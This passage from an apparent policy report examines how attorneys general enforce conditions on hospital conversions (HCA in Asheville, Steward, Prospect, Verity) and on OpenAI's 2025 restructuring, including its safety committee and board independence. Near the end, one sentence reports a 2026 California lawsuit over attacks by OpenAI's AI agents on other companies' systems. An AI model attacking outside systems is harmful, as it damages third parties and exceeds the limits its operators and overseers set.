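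They then compared how often hospitals converted as the scores changed, allowing for lasting differences between hospitals and for nationwide trends. Each extra requirement lowered the likelihood of being for-profit by about 0.06 standard deviations. As a rough illustration, suppose hospitals in the sample were for-profit 5% of the time, which is plausible if one in ten converted at some point. Each requirement would then cut that figure by a little over one percentage point, or about a quarter.

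Herpfer and colleagues tested the three approval requirements separately and found that each reduced conversions. They found no statistically significant effect from four weaker measures: advance notice to the attorney general, a right for the attorney general to challenge the deal but not veto it, public notice or hearings, and monitoring after the sale.

This is some of the best evidence on what makes outside enforcement strong, and it suggests that the power to refuse a conversion matters a great deal. Notice alone may still help, since an attorney general who receives it may negotiate a higher price or a promise to keep the emergency room open. Those gains would not show up in this evidence, because the hospital would still count as converted.

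Herpfer and colleagues also studied how conversion affected hospitals. They used the state laws as an instrument, meaning they looked only at differences in conversion that came from differences in the law. They did this because the hospitals that converted were often already in trouble, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. If the laws affect hospitals only by making conversion harder, any resulting difference in care should come from conversion itself.

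An earlier draft of *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) reported that for-profit hospitals spent less on emergency rooms, treated fewer patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and were less likely to offer social work services. They performed more of the profitable kinds of surgery. Their patients were less satisfied, and nearby nonprofit emergency rooms got busier. The abstract of the 2024 draft repeats the results on emergency rooms and Medicaid.

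The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. In the 2023 draft, a one-standard-deviation increase in the likelihood of being for-profit cuts emergency room spending by $55,000 per bed, although the average hospital spent only about $40,000. The draft's explanation is that certificate-of-need laws mainly affected struggling hospitals with unusually high emergency room costs. These laws are also an imperfect instrument because they restrict investment by hospitals that never consider converting. Herpfer and colleagues found no sign that the laws changed competition between hospitals, which partly answers this objection.

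Tax law may be one reason nonprofit hospitals had provided the services that shrank after conversion, since a hospital must provide them to keep its federal tax exemption. This tax rule helps protect a nonprofit hospital's mission, but it stops applying once the hospital converts, whatever price the attorney general obtained.

Strict review can protect a good hospital from a bad buyer, but blocking a sale can also leave a failing hospital under poor management. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios find that nonprofit hospitals with poor financial results are half as likely to be taken over as comparable for-profit ones, and that stronger oversight explains a substantial part of the gap.

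It is less clear that charities were underpaid on average before the new laws. In *Are Nonprofits Efficient?*, Gertler and Kuan compared hospital sale prices and concluded that the market was competitive and that nonprofits did not sell too cheaply. This seems plausible for hospitals that several chains wanted to buy, but it is less reassuring about a health plan whose own managers were the only bidders. Some charities could also have been badly underpaid even if the average price was fair.

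### What the money became

After a typical conversion, the buyer owns the hospital or insurer, and the sale money endows a conversion foundation, a charity that makes grants, often for health in the same area. Federal tax law helps make the separation between the charity and the company permanent. If the conversion foundation is a private foundation and receives a large block of the company's shares, the 1969 limit on business holdings generally requires it to sell most of them within a few years.

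The foundation can do things the hospital could not, such as pay for vaccinations or a study of air pollution. It also has no reason to cut a useful program just because it loses money. But it cannot decide whom the hospital admits or how long its emergency room stays open. If the attorney general wanted the new owner to keep providing charity care, that had to be a condition of the sale, and someone had to check that the owner complied.

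## Do conditions on an approved sale hold afterwards?

When an attorney general approves a hospital sale with conditions, the buyer tends to keep the promises that are easiest to check, such as spending a stated sum or finishing a building. In four large hospital deals since 2010, buyers were less reliable in keeping promises to maintain services. Three of the four hospital groups involved later went bankrupt, which put even clear promises in doubt.

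### How conditions work

In return for approval, the buyer typically promises to keep certain services open for five or ten years, invest a fixed amount, and treat some patients who cannot pay. These promises go into the purchase agreement or, in states such as California, the attorney general's written consent.

Once the sale closes, the attorney general can no longer threaten to hold it up, so the agreement has to say who will check that the buyer meets the conditions and who may sue if it doesn't. Some agreements provide for an independent monitor, an outside firm that does this checking.

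Minnesota used this approach twice in 2026. The state Attorney General's Office announced that Allina could combine with Sutter, a California hospital system, after they committed to invest $2.15 billion over five years (*Sutter Health, Allina Health enter into 10-year oversight agreement*, 2026). Mukherjee (2026), in *Sanford-North Memorial deal closes after systems ink oversight agreement*, reports that Sanford's deal with North Memorial included ten years of oversight and $600 million of investment. All four systems are nonprofits, so neither deal was a conversion, but the promises work the same way.

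### What HCA promised in Asheville

Mission Health was a nonprofit that ran the main hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, and five small ones nearby. In 2019 it sold them to HCA Healthcare, the for-profit chain formerly called Columbia/HCA. The $1.5 billion in proceeds funded a new conversion foundation, the Dogwood Health Trust.

The state had dropped an earlier set of conditions on Mission before the sale. In 1995 it let Mission merge with an Asheville competitor in return for financial oversight, according to Hall (2025) in *Lessons Learned from HCA’s Purchase of Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina*. The legislature ended that oversight in 2016, which left Mission an unregulated monopoly and, in Hall's view, helped lead to the sale.

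North Carolina's attorney general, Josh Stein, had only limited power to review the HCA deal, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Sues HCA* (2023). He concluded that the price was fair. He also got some of HCA's promises extended from 2024 to 2029 and won the right to enforce them himself, according to his office's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Steins Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023). In January 2019 he wrote that he did not object to the deal.

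But Stein did not change the most important clause, in which HCA promised that for ten years it would "not discontinue the provision of" listed services at Mission Hospital, including emergency, trauma and cancer care. HCA could drop a service if an advisory board, half of whose members represented HCA, consented in writing, or if events beyond HCA's control made the service impossible or commercially unreasonable.

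According to the North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026), Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, wanted the clause to make HCA keep services "generally consistent" with those at signing. HCA resisted, and Paulus accepted a literal list of services instead, writing to HCA's negotiator, "If we don't trust one another, we shouldn't do the deal."

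During the review, a lawyer on Stein's team told colleagues that Mission's board thought HCA had agreed to keep services at current levels, and added, "That's not what the APA [the purchase agreement] says." Stein's office now argues that she meant only that HCA had not promised to maintain every service at the hospital. Even so, the office knew before it approved the sale that the seller and the buyer understood the promise differently.

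### Which promises HCA kept

The sale agreement contained 15 commitments. The independent monitor's reports give a mixed picture of the main ones.

| Promise | How to check it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out two building projects, including a behavioral health hospital | See whether they are finished | Completed |
| Set up a health innovation fund | See whether the money was paid | Completed |
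| Stay in good standing with Medicare and Medicaid | Ask the federal regulator | Potential breach in the 2026 report |
| Maintain a charity care policy | Read the policy and check how HCA applies it | Back in compliance in 2025 |
| Not discontinue emergency and cancer services | The two sides disagree | In court since 2023 |

Affiliated Monitors' *Monitoring Report for Fifth Annual Compliance Review Cycle* (2024) lists the first two as complete. Hall thinks most of the building work would probably have happened without a sale. HCA also agreed to keep the five smaller hospitals open for ten years unless that became commercially unreasonable. This commitment may matter more to the towns that depend on those hospitals.

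Other promises were short. HCA had to keep one long-term care service for two years and a group of community programs, including cancer education and support for rural ambulance services, for only one year.

HCA could comply with the terms of its charity care promise while providing less free care. Mission's board chose HCA's standard policy because it looked slightly more generous than Mission's. Hall found that the policy covered only urgent treatment, and that HCA usually asked eligible patients for a large deposit first. The share of patients Mission reported treating as charity cases fell substantially. A promise to provide a set amount of free care, adjusted for the number of uninsured patients, would have been harder to get around.

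Hall also found that HCA had cut patient-care staffing at Mission from above the average for similar hospitals to the bottom of their range. Nearly all of Mission's cancer doctors left. Its profits rose to more than $100 million a year, several times what it had earned as a nonprofit.

Arnold Ventures, which funded Hall's study, also supports a law firm that is suing HCA. Hall says the funder had no say in the research. The study includes some evidence in HCA's favor. Most of Mission's overall quality ratings did not fall sharply, although patients' ratings of their experience did. HCA also got critical supplies to the hospital faster than some others could during the pandemic and after Hurricane Helene in 2024. But Hall found no credible person openly claiming the region was better off with HCA in charge.

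### The argument over "discontinue"

Stein sued HCA in December 2023, and his successor, Jeff Jackson, continued the case. The state argues that HCA must provide the listed services at least at the level Mission did before the sale. HCA argues that it breaks its promise only if it eliminates a service completely.

Oncologists employed by Mission saw 128 new cancer patients in December 2022 and ten in December 2023. That drop is strong evidence of a breach on the state's reading, but on HCA's, ten patients are enough to show that the service still exists. HCA argued that it had not discontinued complex care for adults with blood cancer, because it had treated at least four of them.

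In July 2026 Judge Julianna Earp ruled that both readings were reasonable and that only a trial could settle which one the parties had intended. But she rejected HCA's claim that "provision" meant supplying only the building, equipment and staff in case any doctors chose to treat patients there, and ruled that HCA must make the services available.

The trauma promise was more specific. It required emergency and trauma care "generally consistent" with the hospital's existing Level II trauma program, and the American College of Surgeons publishes standards for those programs. One of the standards allows no more than two patients per nurse in intensive care. HCA's own witness testified that Mission exceeded that limit in 2023, but fewer than four times a month. Earp left for trial the question of whether missing the standard up to 48 times a year was "generally consistent" with it. "Generally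 consistent," Paulus's favorite phrase, had survived in this part of the agreement and made a measurable standard much easier to dispute.

The state lost one claim outright, its allegation that HCA failed to provide ear, nose and throat surgery around the clock. Earp found that the state had not identified any evidence for this.

HCA argued that Stein's office had known how HCA read the clause, let the sale go ahead, and could not now take a different position. Courts rarely allow this kind of defense against the government, but Earp held that it was available in principle because Jackson was enforcing a contractual right rather than using a governmental power. She left the facts for trial. In other states too, an attorney general who relies on a contract may have to answer for what the office knew and said when it approved the deal.

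McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA* reports that the case has no trial date yet, and Carolina Journal's *Retiring judge allows Jackson’s Asheville hospital lawsuit to proceed* reports that Earp is retiring. In October 2026 HCA was also disputing that the state had any authority to enforce the agreement, according to North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority* (2026). The ten-year promise ends in January 2029. After that, HCA must still keep the listed services, but it may stop one if the hospital lacks the doctors or clinical staff to provide it. This exception makes the later promise much weaker, because the dispute centers on staff shortages.

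### The monitor and the missing penalty

Dogwood chooses and pays the monitor, but HCA and the attorney general must both approve the choice. The monitor's team cannot include anyone who worked for HCA or Mission within the previous five years. This arrangement is better than letting HCA hire its own inspector, but it spends money meant for public health on checking a very profitable company.

HCA must report on its own compliance by April 30 each year, and Dogwood then has 90 days to tell the attorney general about any potential breach. HCA has consistently rated its own compliance favorably, and its spokesperson said it had met or exceeded its commitments, according to Asheville Watchdog's *HCA hands itself a clean bill of health for Mission sale agreement*.

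In a letter, the North Carolina Attorney General's Office (2023) told the first monitor, Gibbins Advisors, to improve its oversight and called an effective monitor "a critical condition" of the sale. Dogwood replaced Gibbins with Affiliated Monitors in 2024.

The new monitor had trouble getting information. Dogwood sent HCA the first request for documents on March 5, 2024, and HCA answered on May 24, seven weeks before the monitor's report was due. The monitor listed people it wanted to interview, but HCA arranged only one conversation, about charity care. Two years later the monitor was still complaining that HCA withheld records, according to Clifford (2026), a reporter for the Asheville Watchdog. HCA said it had supplied everything the monitor asked for.

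Even so, the monitor was useful because it found potential breaches year after year. In its 2026 report, it raised concerns about industrial rehabilitation and some children's specialties, which were not part of the lawsuit. But it cannot order HCA to do anything. If Dogwood does not act, the attorney general can sue in its place, but only after notifying Dogwood and waiting 40 days.

If the state wins, the remedy is specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. "There's no monetary penalties or anything like that," Dogwood's lawyer said in Carolina Public Press' *Mission Hospital plan of correction*. So if HCA has been saving money by breaking its promise, it can keep what it saved while the case goes on, which gives it little financial reason to hurry.

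Federal regulators have a much stronger threat because they can stop Medicare and Medicaid payments, and few hospitals could survive without that money. By January 2026 they had warned Mission four times that patients were in "immediate jeopardy". Hall saw signs of improvement after an earlier warning and the state's lawsuit, but he doubted the improvement would last. But carrying out the federal threat could close the only major trauma center in western North Carolina.

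### Steward kept its promises until they expired

In 2010 Massachusetts Attorney General Martha Coakley approved the sale of Caritas Christi, a Catholic group of six hospitals, to Steward Health Care, a new company owned by the private equity firm Cerberus. Caritas was short of money and had a large pension deficit. Steward agreed to take on the pensions, invest $400 million in the hospitals and keep them open for a limited period. The attorney general's office monitored Steward for five years.

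Steward made the promised investment, so the conditions worked for the first few years. The monitoring ended in 2015. In 2016 Steward sold its hospitals' land and buildings to a property company, Medical Properties Trust, for about $1.2 billion and leased them back. The deal helped Cerberus recover its investment and left the hospitals paying rent.

Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. That August it closed Carney Hospital in Boston, one of the original six, and Nashoba Valley Medical Center, which it had bought separately. State rules called for 120 days' notice of a closure, but Steward closed both about five weeks after announcing the closures. Nonprofit operators took over most of its other Massachusetts hospitals, with financial help from the state.

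Coakley might not have got much more from a buyer in 2010, and Caritas could have failed sooner without a sale. But a limit on selling the buildings or taking on debt would have protected the hospitals for longer than a promise to spend money on them. In January 2025 Massachusetts passed a law that bars the state from licensing new hospitals whose main campus belongs to this kind of property company.

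### Prospect in two states

Prospect Medical Holdings, a for-profit chain based in California, bought two hospitals in Rhode Island in 2014 and the Crozer-Keystone system in Pennsylvania in 2016. Its main owner was Leonard Green, another private equity firm. In 2018 Prospect borrowed heavily and paid its owners $457 million.

When Leonard Green wanted to sell its stake in Prospect to the other owners, it needed approval from Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha. He approved the sale in 2021 on condition that $80 million for the Rhode Island hospitals went into escrow, an account held by a third party that releases the money only on agreed terms. He also required Prospect to keep paying the hospitals' bills within 90 days. Prospect fell behind, Neronha sued in 2023, and in 2024 a judge ordered it to pay about $17 million it owed suppliers. The 90-day deadline left far less room for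 dispute than a condition worded as "shall not discontinue".

Pennsylvania had weaker protection. In 2022 Prospect planned to turn Delaware County Memorial Hospital, part of the Crozer system, into a psychiatric hospital. The foundation created from the 2016 sale sued, arguing that the purchase agreement required Prospect to keep general hospital care there. A judge granted an injunction, but the hospital was already losing staff. That November the state health department shut the emergency room because the hospital could not staff it safely, and the hospital closed.

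The attorney general's office sued Prospect in October 2024 and asked a court to put someone else in charge of Crozer. Prospect filed for bankruptcy in January 2025. Public and charitable money kept Crozer running for a few more months while officials looked for a buyer. Its main hospital closed in May, more than a year before the ten-year promises from 2016 were due to end.

The two Rhode Island hospitals were still open at the end of 2025. The escrow is probably only part of the reason, since the hospitals also had a prospective buyer and Neronha had intervened before Prospect ran out of money. But the escrow at least gave the state cash that Prospect's owners could not pay out to themselves.

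### How a bankruptcy court treated Verity's conditions

The Daughters of Charity, a Catholic order, ran six struggling hospitals in California. In early 2015 Attorney General Kamala Harris approved the sale of the hospitals to the for-profit chain Prime Healthcare, on condition that it keep most services for ten years. Prime called the conditions too burdensome and withdrew. That December Harris approved a different deal, with similar conditions, in which a hedge fund provided money and took over management while the hospitals stayed nonprofit. The hospital group took the name Verity.

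Verity filed for bankruptcy in August 2018, less than three years later, and began selling its hospitals. A bankruptcy court can often sell property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it. The old owner's lenders, for example, can claim a share of the sale money but cannot pursue the buyer. The legal question was whether the state's conditions were such an interest.

The state had a good argument that the conditions should survive. Since 2005, federal bankruptcy law has required bankrupt nonprofits to follow state rules on transferring charitable property. California's rules gave the attorney general a say in hospital sales.

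Santa Clara County offered $235 million for two of the hospitals but did not want to accept all of Harris's conditions. Her successor, Xavier Becerra, objected, but Judge Ernest Robles ruled for the county in *In re Verity Health System of California* (2018). He held that the conditions were an interest the court could remove, and that California's review law did not give Becerra power over a sale to a public body. The county kept both hospitals open after taking them over, so removing the conditions arguably served the purpose for which they were imposed.

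In the next sale, a for-profit company, Strategic Global Management, agreed to pay $610 million for Verity's remaining hospitals and accepted some of the conditions. Becerra approved the sale but added more conditions, which the buyer objected to. In October 2019 Robles ruled that Verity could sell without the additional conditions. The buyer still failed to complete the purchase, though Becerra's critics could blame his conditions for the delay. St. Vincent Medical Center in Los Angeles closed in January 2020.

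One judge made these rulings, and other bankruptcy courts do not have to follow them. But they give buyers a reason to wait for bankruptcy before making an offer, since a buyer may then get the same hospital with fewer obligations. Steward and Prospect were for-profit companies, so the federal rule for nonprofits did not protect the states' conditions in their bankruptcies.

### The price of a promise that holds

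An attorney general could write stronger conditions than most of these. Suppose a buyer can save $20 million a year by cutting nurses below the promised level, and a lawsuit takes five years. If the court can only order the buyer to rehire them, the buyer keeps the $100 million it saved. The agreement could instead set a minimum number of nurses per patient and charge the buyer $25 million for each year the hospital falls short, paid from an escrow account the buyer funds at closing. The buyer would then lose money by cutting nurses, and the state would be much more likely to collect if the buyer went bankrupt.

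A fixed numerical requirement, such as a staffing ratio, may make sense today but be wasteful in eight years if treatment changes, so the agreement would need to let someone independent revise it. A board on which the buyer has half the votes is a poor choice for that job.

The bigger problem is that buyers will pay less for a hospital that comes with strict promises. If the buyer in this example would have paid $500 million with no conditions, and expected to save $20 million a year for ten years by cutting nurses, a promise it could not escape might reduce its offer to about $300 million. The conversion foundation would then receive $200 million less so that the hospital could keep its nurses. A weak hospital might find no buyer at all.

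A vague promise postpones the choice between a high price and a firm commitment. The buyer can pay close to the full price because it expects to have room to cut services, and the seller's board can tell the town that its hospital is safe. An attorney general who sees a very high price next to a generous promise should ask the buyer to explain in writing what it thinks it has promised.

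## What did Delaware and California obtain from OpenAI?

In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged its claim on the company's largest future profits for ordinary shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the change after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. The charity kept far more control than it would have under OpenAI's first plan. Whether it got a fair price is harder to tell, because some important numbers were still secret in mid-2026.

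### The structure OpenAI wanted to leave

OpenAI's founders expected donations to pay for their research. Computing costs soon made that impossible, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released in 2018.

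In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Investors and employees could earn profits only up to a cap, and the nonprofit would get everything above it. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and OpenAI warned investors that its mission came before making a profit.

The nonprofit's control of the company proved weak in November 2023, when its board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but soon took him back after nearly all of the employees supported him.

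In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold a minority stake and do charitable work in health care, education and science. Much like the foundations created by hospital sales, the nonprofit would have had a lot of money but no control over the business it used to run.

OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many investors had turned the company down because it could not offer them ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubted that the change was necessary. The Obsolete newsletter article *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* quotes his argument that capping returns at 100 times the original investment hardly limits fundraising.

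### How the two reviews went

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news of OpenAI's intentions got out. She hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis to support her director of fraud and consumer protection, Owen Lefkon, in the talks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). Her spokesman told the paper that the state rarely intervenes this way and that such cases usually involve hospitals.

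Bonta was under pressure from several organizations. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had been writing to him since January 2024. The Markup (2025) reports that Meta, an OpenAI competitor, urged him in December 2024 to stop the change. Meta warned that other startups would copy OpenAI and use a nonprofit's tax status until they began to make money.

On April 9, 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked Bonta to sue (San Francisco Foundation, *Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025). The coalition argued that a charity operating in California holds all its assets in charitable trust, wherever it is incorporated. OpenAI had moved its staff and research into the for-profit subsidiary in 2019, which the coalition considered acceptable only because the nonprofit's board kept clear control. In the coalition's view, Altman's return had shown that the board could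 not use that control, and the new plan would remove it. The coalition wanted a court to halt the restructuring and move the charity's assets to independent nonprofits.

The same month, former OpenAI employees and others sent the Not For Private Gain open letter to both attorneys general. Fortune reports that the letter called the plan a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charitable purpose. The phrase comes from *Kirby*, the Delaware ruling that a charity has no power to take actions that pose such a threat.

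On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, although the profit caps would still be removed. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI's lawyers also credited conversations with civic leaders.

On September 5, while their reviews continued, Jennings and Bonta wrote to OpenAI that it was not doing enough to make its products safe. They were writing after a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, each of which followed long exchanges with ChatGPT. They wrote that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI’s charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Miller (2025), in *OpenAI approval for transition to for-profit hinges on safety, US states warn*, read this as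 a warning that the restructuring itself was at risk. This was an unusual use of charity law. An attorney general who thinks Google's chatbot is dangerous can't make the same argument, because Google has no charitable mission.

OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final deal on October 10 and 13, and the deal closed on October 28. That was too little time to properly review a $500 billion company, so the review depended on the long talks beforehand.

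Both sides had leverage. According to Obsolete, the Japanese investor SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion only when the restructuring went through, so a lawsuit would have been expensive for OpenAI even if the state eventually lost. OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it did not get its way. Altman later wrote that he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued.

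### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement of 28 paragraphs dated October 27. Delaware issued its statement of no objection the next day. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the two documents the "restructuring agreements". The table lists their corresponding main terms, using paragraph numbers from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

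| Subject | Main term | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them | 2 | 1 |
| Mission | OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation | 3 | 2 |
| Safety decisions | OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission | 8 | 6 |
| Safety and Security Committee | It stays with the Foundation and can halt a release | 9–11 | 7–9 |
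| Separate directors | A second director serves only on the Foundation's board within a year | 14 | 12 |
| Public reports | OpenAI Group reports on its mission at least once a year | 17 | 15 |
| Meetings | Company executives are available quarterly, Foundation directors twice a year | 18 | 16 |
| Notice | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice of major changes | 19 | 17 |
| Experts | The Foundation pays for the state's experts on those changes | 20 | 18 |

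The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors through its Class N shares and can remove directors. Not For Private Gain points out that the company's certificate of incorporation also allows shareholders to remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation started with 26% of the shares. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to reach two thirds without the Foundation, and the Foundation would still choose the replacements. Removal by shareholders is therefore a small threat for now, but it grows if new share issues shrink the Foundation's stake.

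Under paragraph 7 of the California memorandum, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change the company's mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or a material part of its assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to weaken the rights of those shares or, with some exceptions, to create other shares that vote for directors. The company therefore can't dilute the Foundation's control unless the Foundation's board agrees.

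The 21-day notice covers changes that board might agree to. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before consenting to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares. The 21 days do not begin until the notice is complete. The requirement applies even if the Foundation gives up votes but keeps its shares, a case California's general notice law may not cover. Bonta or his successor cannot veto the change and would still have to persuade a judge to stop it. In the study of hospital conversions by Herpfer and colleagues, advance notice alone had no measurable effect.

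### The rules on safety

Suppose delaying a model's release for two more months of testing would cost OpenAI Group $2 billion in sales. Its directors would normally weigh that loss against the public benefit. Under paragraph 8, they may not consider the loss if the decision concerns safety or security.

Not For Private Gain considers this the most important concession. But the memorandum does not define safety and security issues, except to include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides. The group regrets that the rule does not explicitly cover other conflicts between profit and the mission, such as lobbying. A board could treat a decision to speed up research as a commercial matter, even though the decision may affect safety more than the timing of any one release does.

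The committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its first chair under the agreement was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but can attend all of its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

In paragraph 9, OpenAI promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions, "consistent with current practice", meaning the practice before the restructuring. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI had not published the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers when it signed. The dispute over HCA's hospital in Asheville partly concerns a similar promise to keep care "generally consistent" with an earlier program.

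In *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (CalMatters, 2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. He added that much would depend on who its members were and how close they were to OpenAI. The memorandum does not require a full-time staff, and Not For Private Gain doubts that part-time directors can supervise thousands of employees without one. Paragraph 13 does let the Foundation use OpenAI Group's employees, research and models free of charge when it reasonably needs them. If the two sides disagree about what the Foundation needs, its board decides.

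### The same people on both boards

When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The agreements required only one more Foundation-only director within a year. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026.

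Most of the people who can fire OpenAI Group's directors are therefore OpenAI Group directors themselves. As Foundation directors, they owe their loyalty to the mission, but as OpenAI Group directors, they must also consider the shareholders on matters other than safety. Paragraph 21 requires annual training on these duties, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide. Not For Private Gain warns that if the shared directors are loyal mostly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them will have little effect.

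Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Obsolete, is somewhat more hopeful. He thinks the directors' legal duty to the mission gives the attorneys general a continuing reason to intervene, for example if the Foundation keeps a director who is undermining the mission.

The meetings and public reports make that kind of supervision more likely, and Delaware does not require other public benefit corporations to report to the public. Not For Private Gain says the attorneys general may watch OpenAI more closely than before, even though the charity controls less of the business. But the memorandum does not require an independent monitor like those used in some hospital deals, and OpenAI pays for the state's experts only when they review a major change.

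A few of the promises are weak. Although the September letter was severe, paragraph 12 commits OpenAI only to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others. Paragraph 1 keeps both headquarters in California, subject to the boards' other duties, and the preamble emphasizes jobs and tax revenue. Jobs and tax revenue are a proper concern for an elected official, as the Hershey jobs were for Mike Fisher, but they have little to do with OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity.

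### How binding is the California memorandum?

California's promise not to object rests on information OpenAI gave Attorney General Bonta, including that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit (paragraphs 22 and 28). The promise also depended on OpenAI not having left out anything material, and Bonta expressly reserved all of the state's rights.

This is valuable because, under *Kirby*, an attorney general's silence can count as approval. If OpenAI misled California, the state has a written basis for reopening the matter. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition made this argument in May 2026, when it asked Bonta to revisit the deal. It believed that evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI increasingly suggested the company had withheld important facts (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). But reopening a completed deal is much harder than refusing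 to approve it, particularly once new investors have bought shares.

Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both sides accepted its jurisdiction. California therefore won't have to argue about whether it can enforce these terms against a Delaware charity. In May, OpenAI's lawyers had carefully avoided the question of California's authority.

The memorandum has no end date, unlike HCA's and Steward's hospital promises, which covered a fixed number of years. It ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot end it alone. But a future attorney general could agree to end it without a judge's approval or a hearing.

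It also sets no penalty for a breach. California would have to sue and ask the court to order compliance, much as North Carolina is doing with HCA. Only the nonprofit is a party, although many of the promises concern OpenAI Group's conduct, so the state would probably have to argue that the Foundation had failed to make its company comply. California sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group under different laws in November 2026, over attacks by OpenAI's AI agents on other companies' systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes on its first page.

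Under Paragraph 2, the Foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares, which would end the Foundation's rights to appoint directors and veto major decisions. Giving up the shares would presumably count as a change of control, so the attorney general should get 21 days' notice. The directors would also have to show that the move served the mission, and a court might see it as the kind of threat that *Kirby* forbids.

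OpenAI Group's own board decides whether its directors are independent. Paragraph 15 requires a majority of directors to have no relationship that could compromise their judgment, "in the determination of the PBC Board" (PBC means public benefit corporation). Obsolete applied a stricter test to the eight directors at the time. Altman did not qualify because he was an employee. Watchdog groups had found that three others (Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo) ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or could profit from its work. Excluding those four would have left four independent directors, one short of a majority.

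### What the charity was paid

The Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at the company's valuation of $500 billion. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors got the rest. The Foundation's share had grown during the talks. In January 2025 the press reported a stake of about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain puts at 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. By September, OpenAI was offering a stake worth $100 billion.

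The Foundation can sell these ordinary shares and still appoint the directors, because that power comes with the Class N shares. The agreements therefore treat the charity's money separately from its control of the company, and a good result on one does not make up for a bad result on the other.

It is hard to say whether 26% was enough, because the nonprofit's old share of the profits was not a fixed percentage. Press reports in 2023 put its ordinary stake at about 2%, but it was also entitled to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. The terms of those caps are not fully public, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose investors could receive at most $1 trillion in total. The charity would get 2% of the profits until investors reached that limit, and all of the profits after that.

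| Total profits paid out | Charity's share with caps | Charity's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | about $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the charity does better with ordinary stock unless the company becomes enormously profitable. OpenAI created the caps because it thought an outcome as extreme as the one in the last row was possible. Obsolete cites estimates by the economist Anton Korinek that would put OpenAI's value at $30.9 trillion if it built artificial general intelligence. With the caps, most of that would have gone to the nonprofit.

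The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price. OpenAI says the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and that the Foundation gets more shares the further the price exceeds that level. The warrant restores some of what the charity lost when OpenAI removed the caps. But PitchBook (2026) reports that the number of shares was still undisclosed in the second quarter of 2026, so outsiders could not tell how much. Not For Private Gain adds that rewarding such rapid growth might make the Foundation less willing to delay a dangerous model.

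In Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, co-president Robert Weissman proposed pricing the lost caps by comparing OpenAI's $500 billion valuation with what the company would be worth if the caps stayed. If it would be worth $350 billion with the caps, OpenAI would owe the charity at least $150 billion. This is a demanding standard because it gives the charity the entire gain, while *Kirby* required only a price above the charity's next best option. Even under *Kirby*, a court would have had to value the caps, because OpenAI's nonprofit could have kept them.

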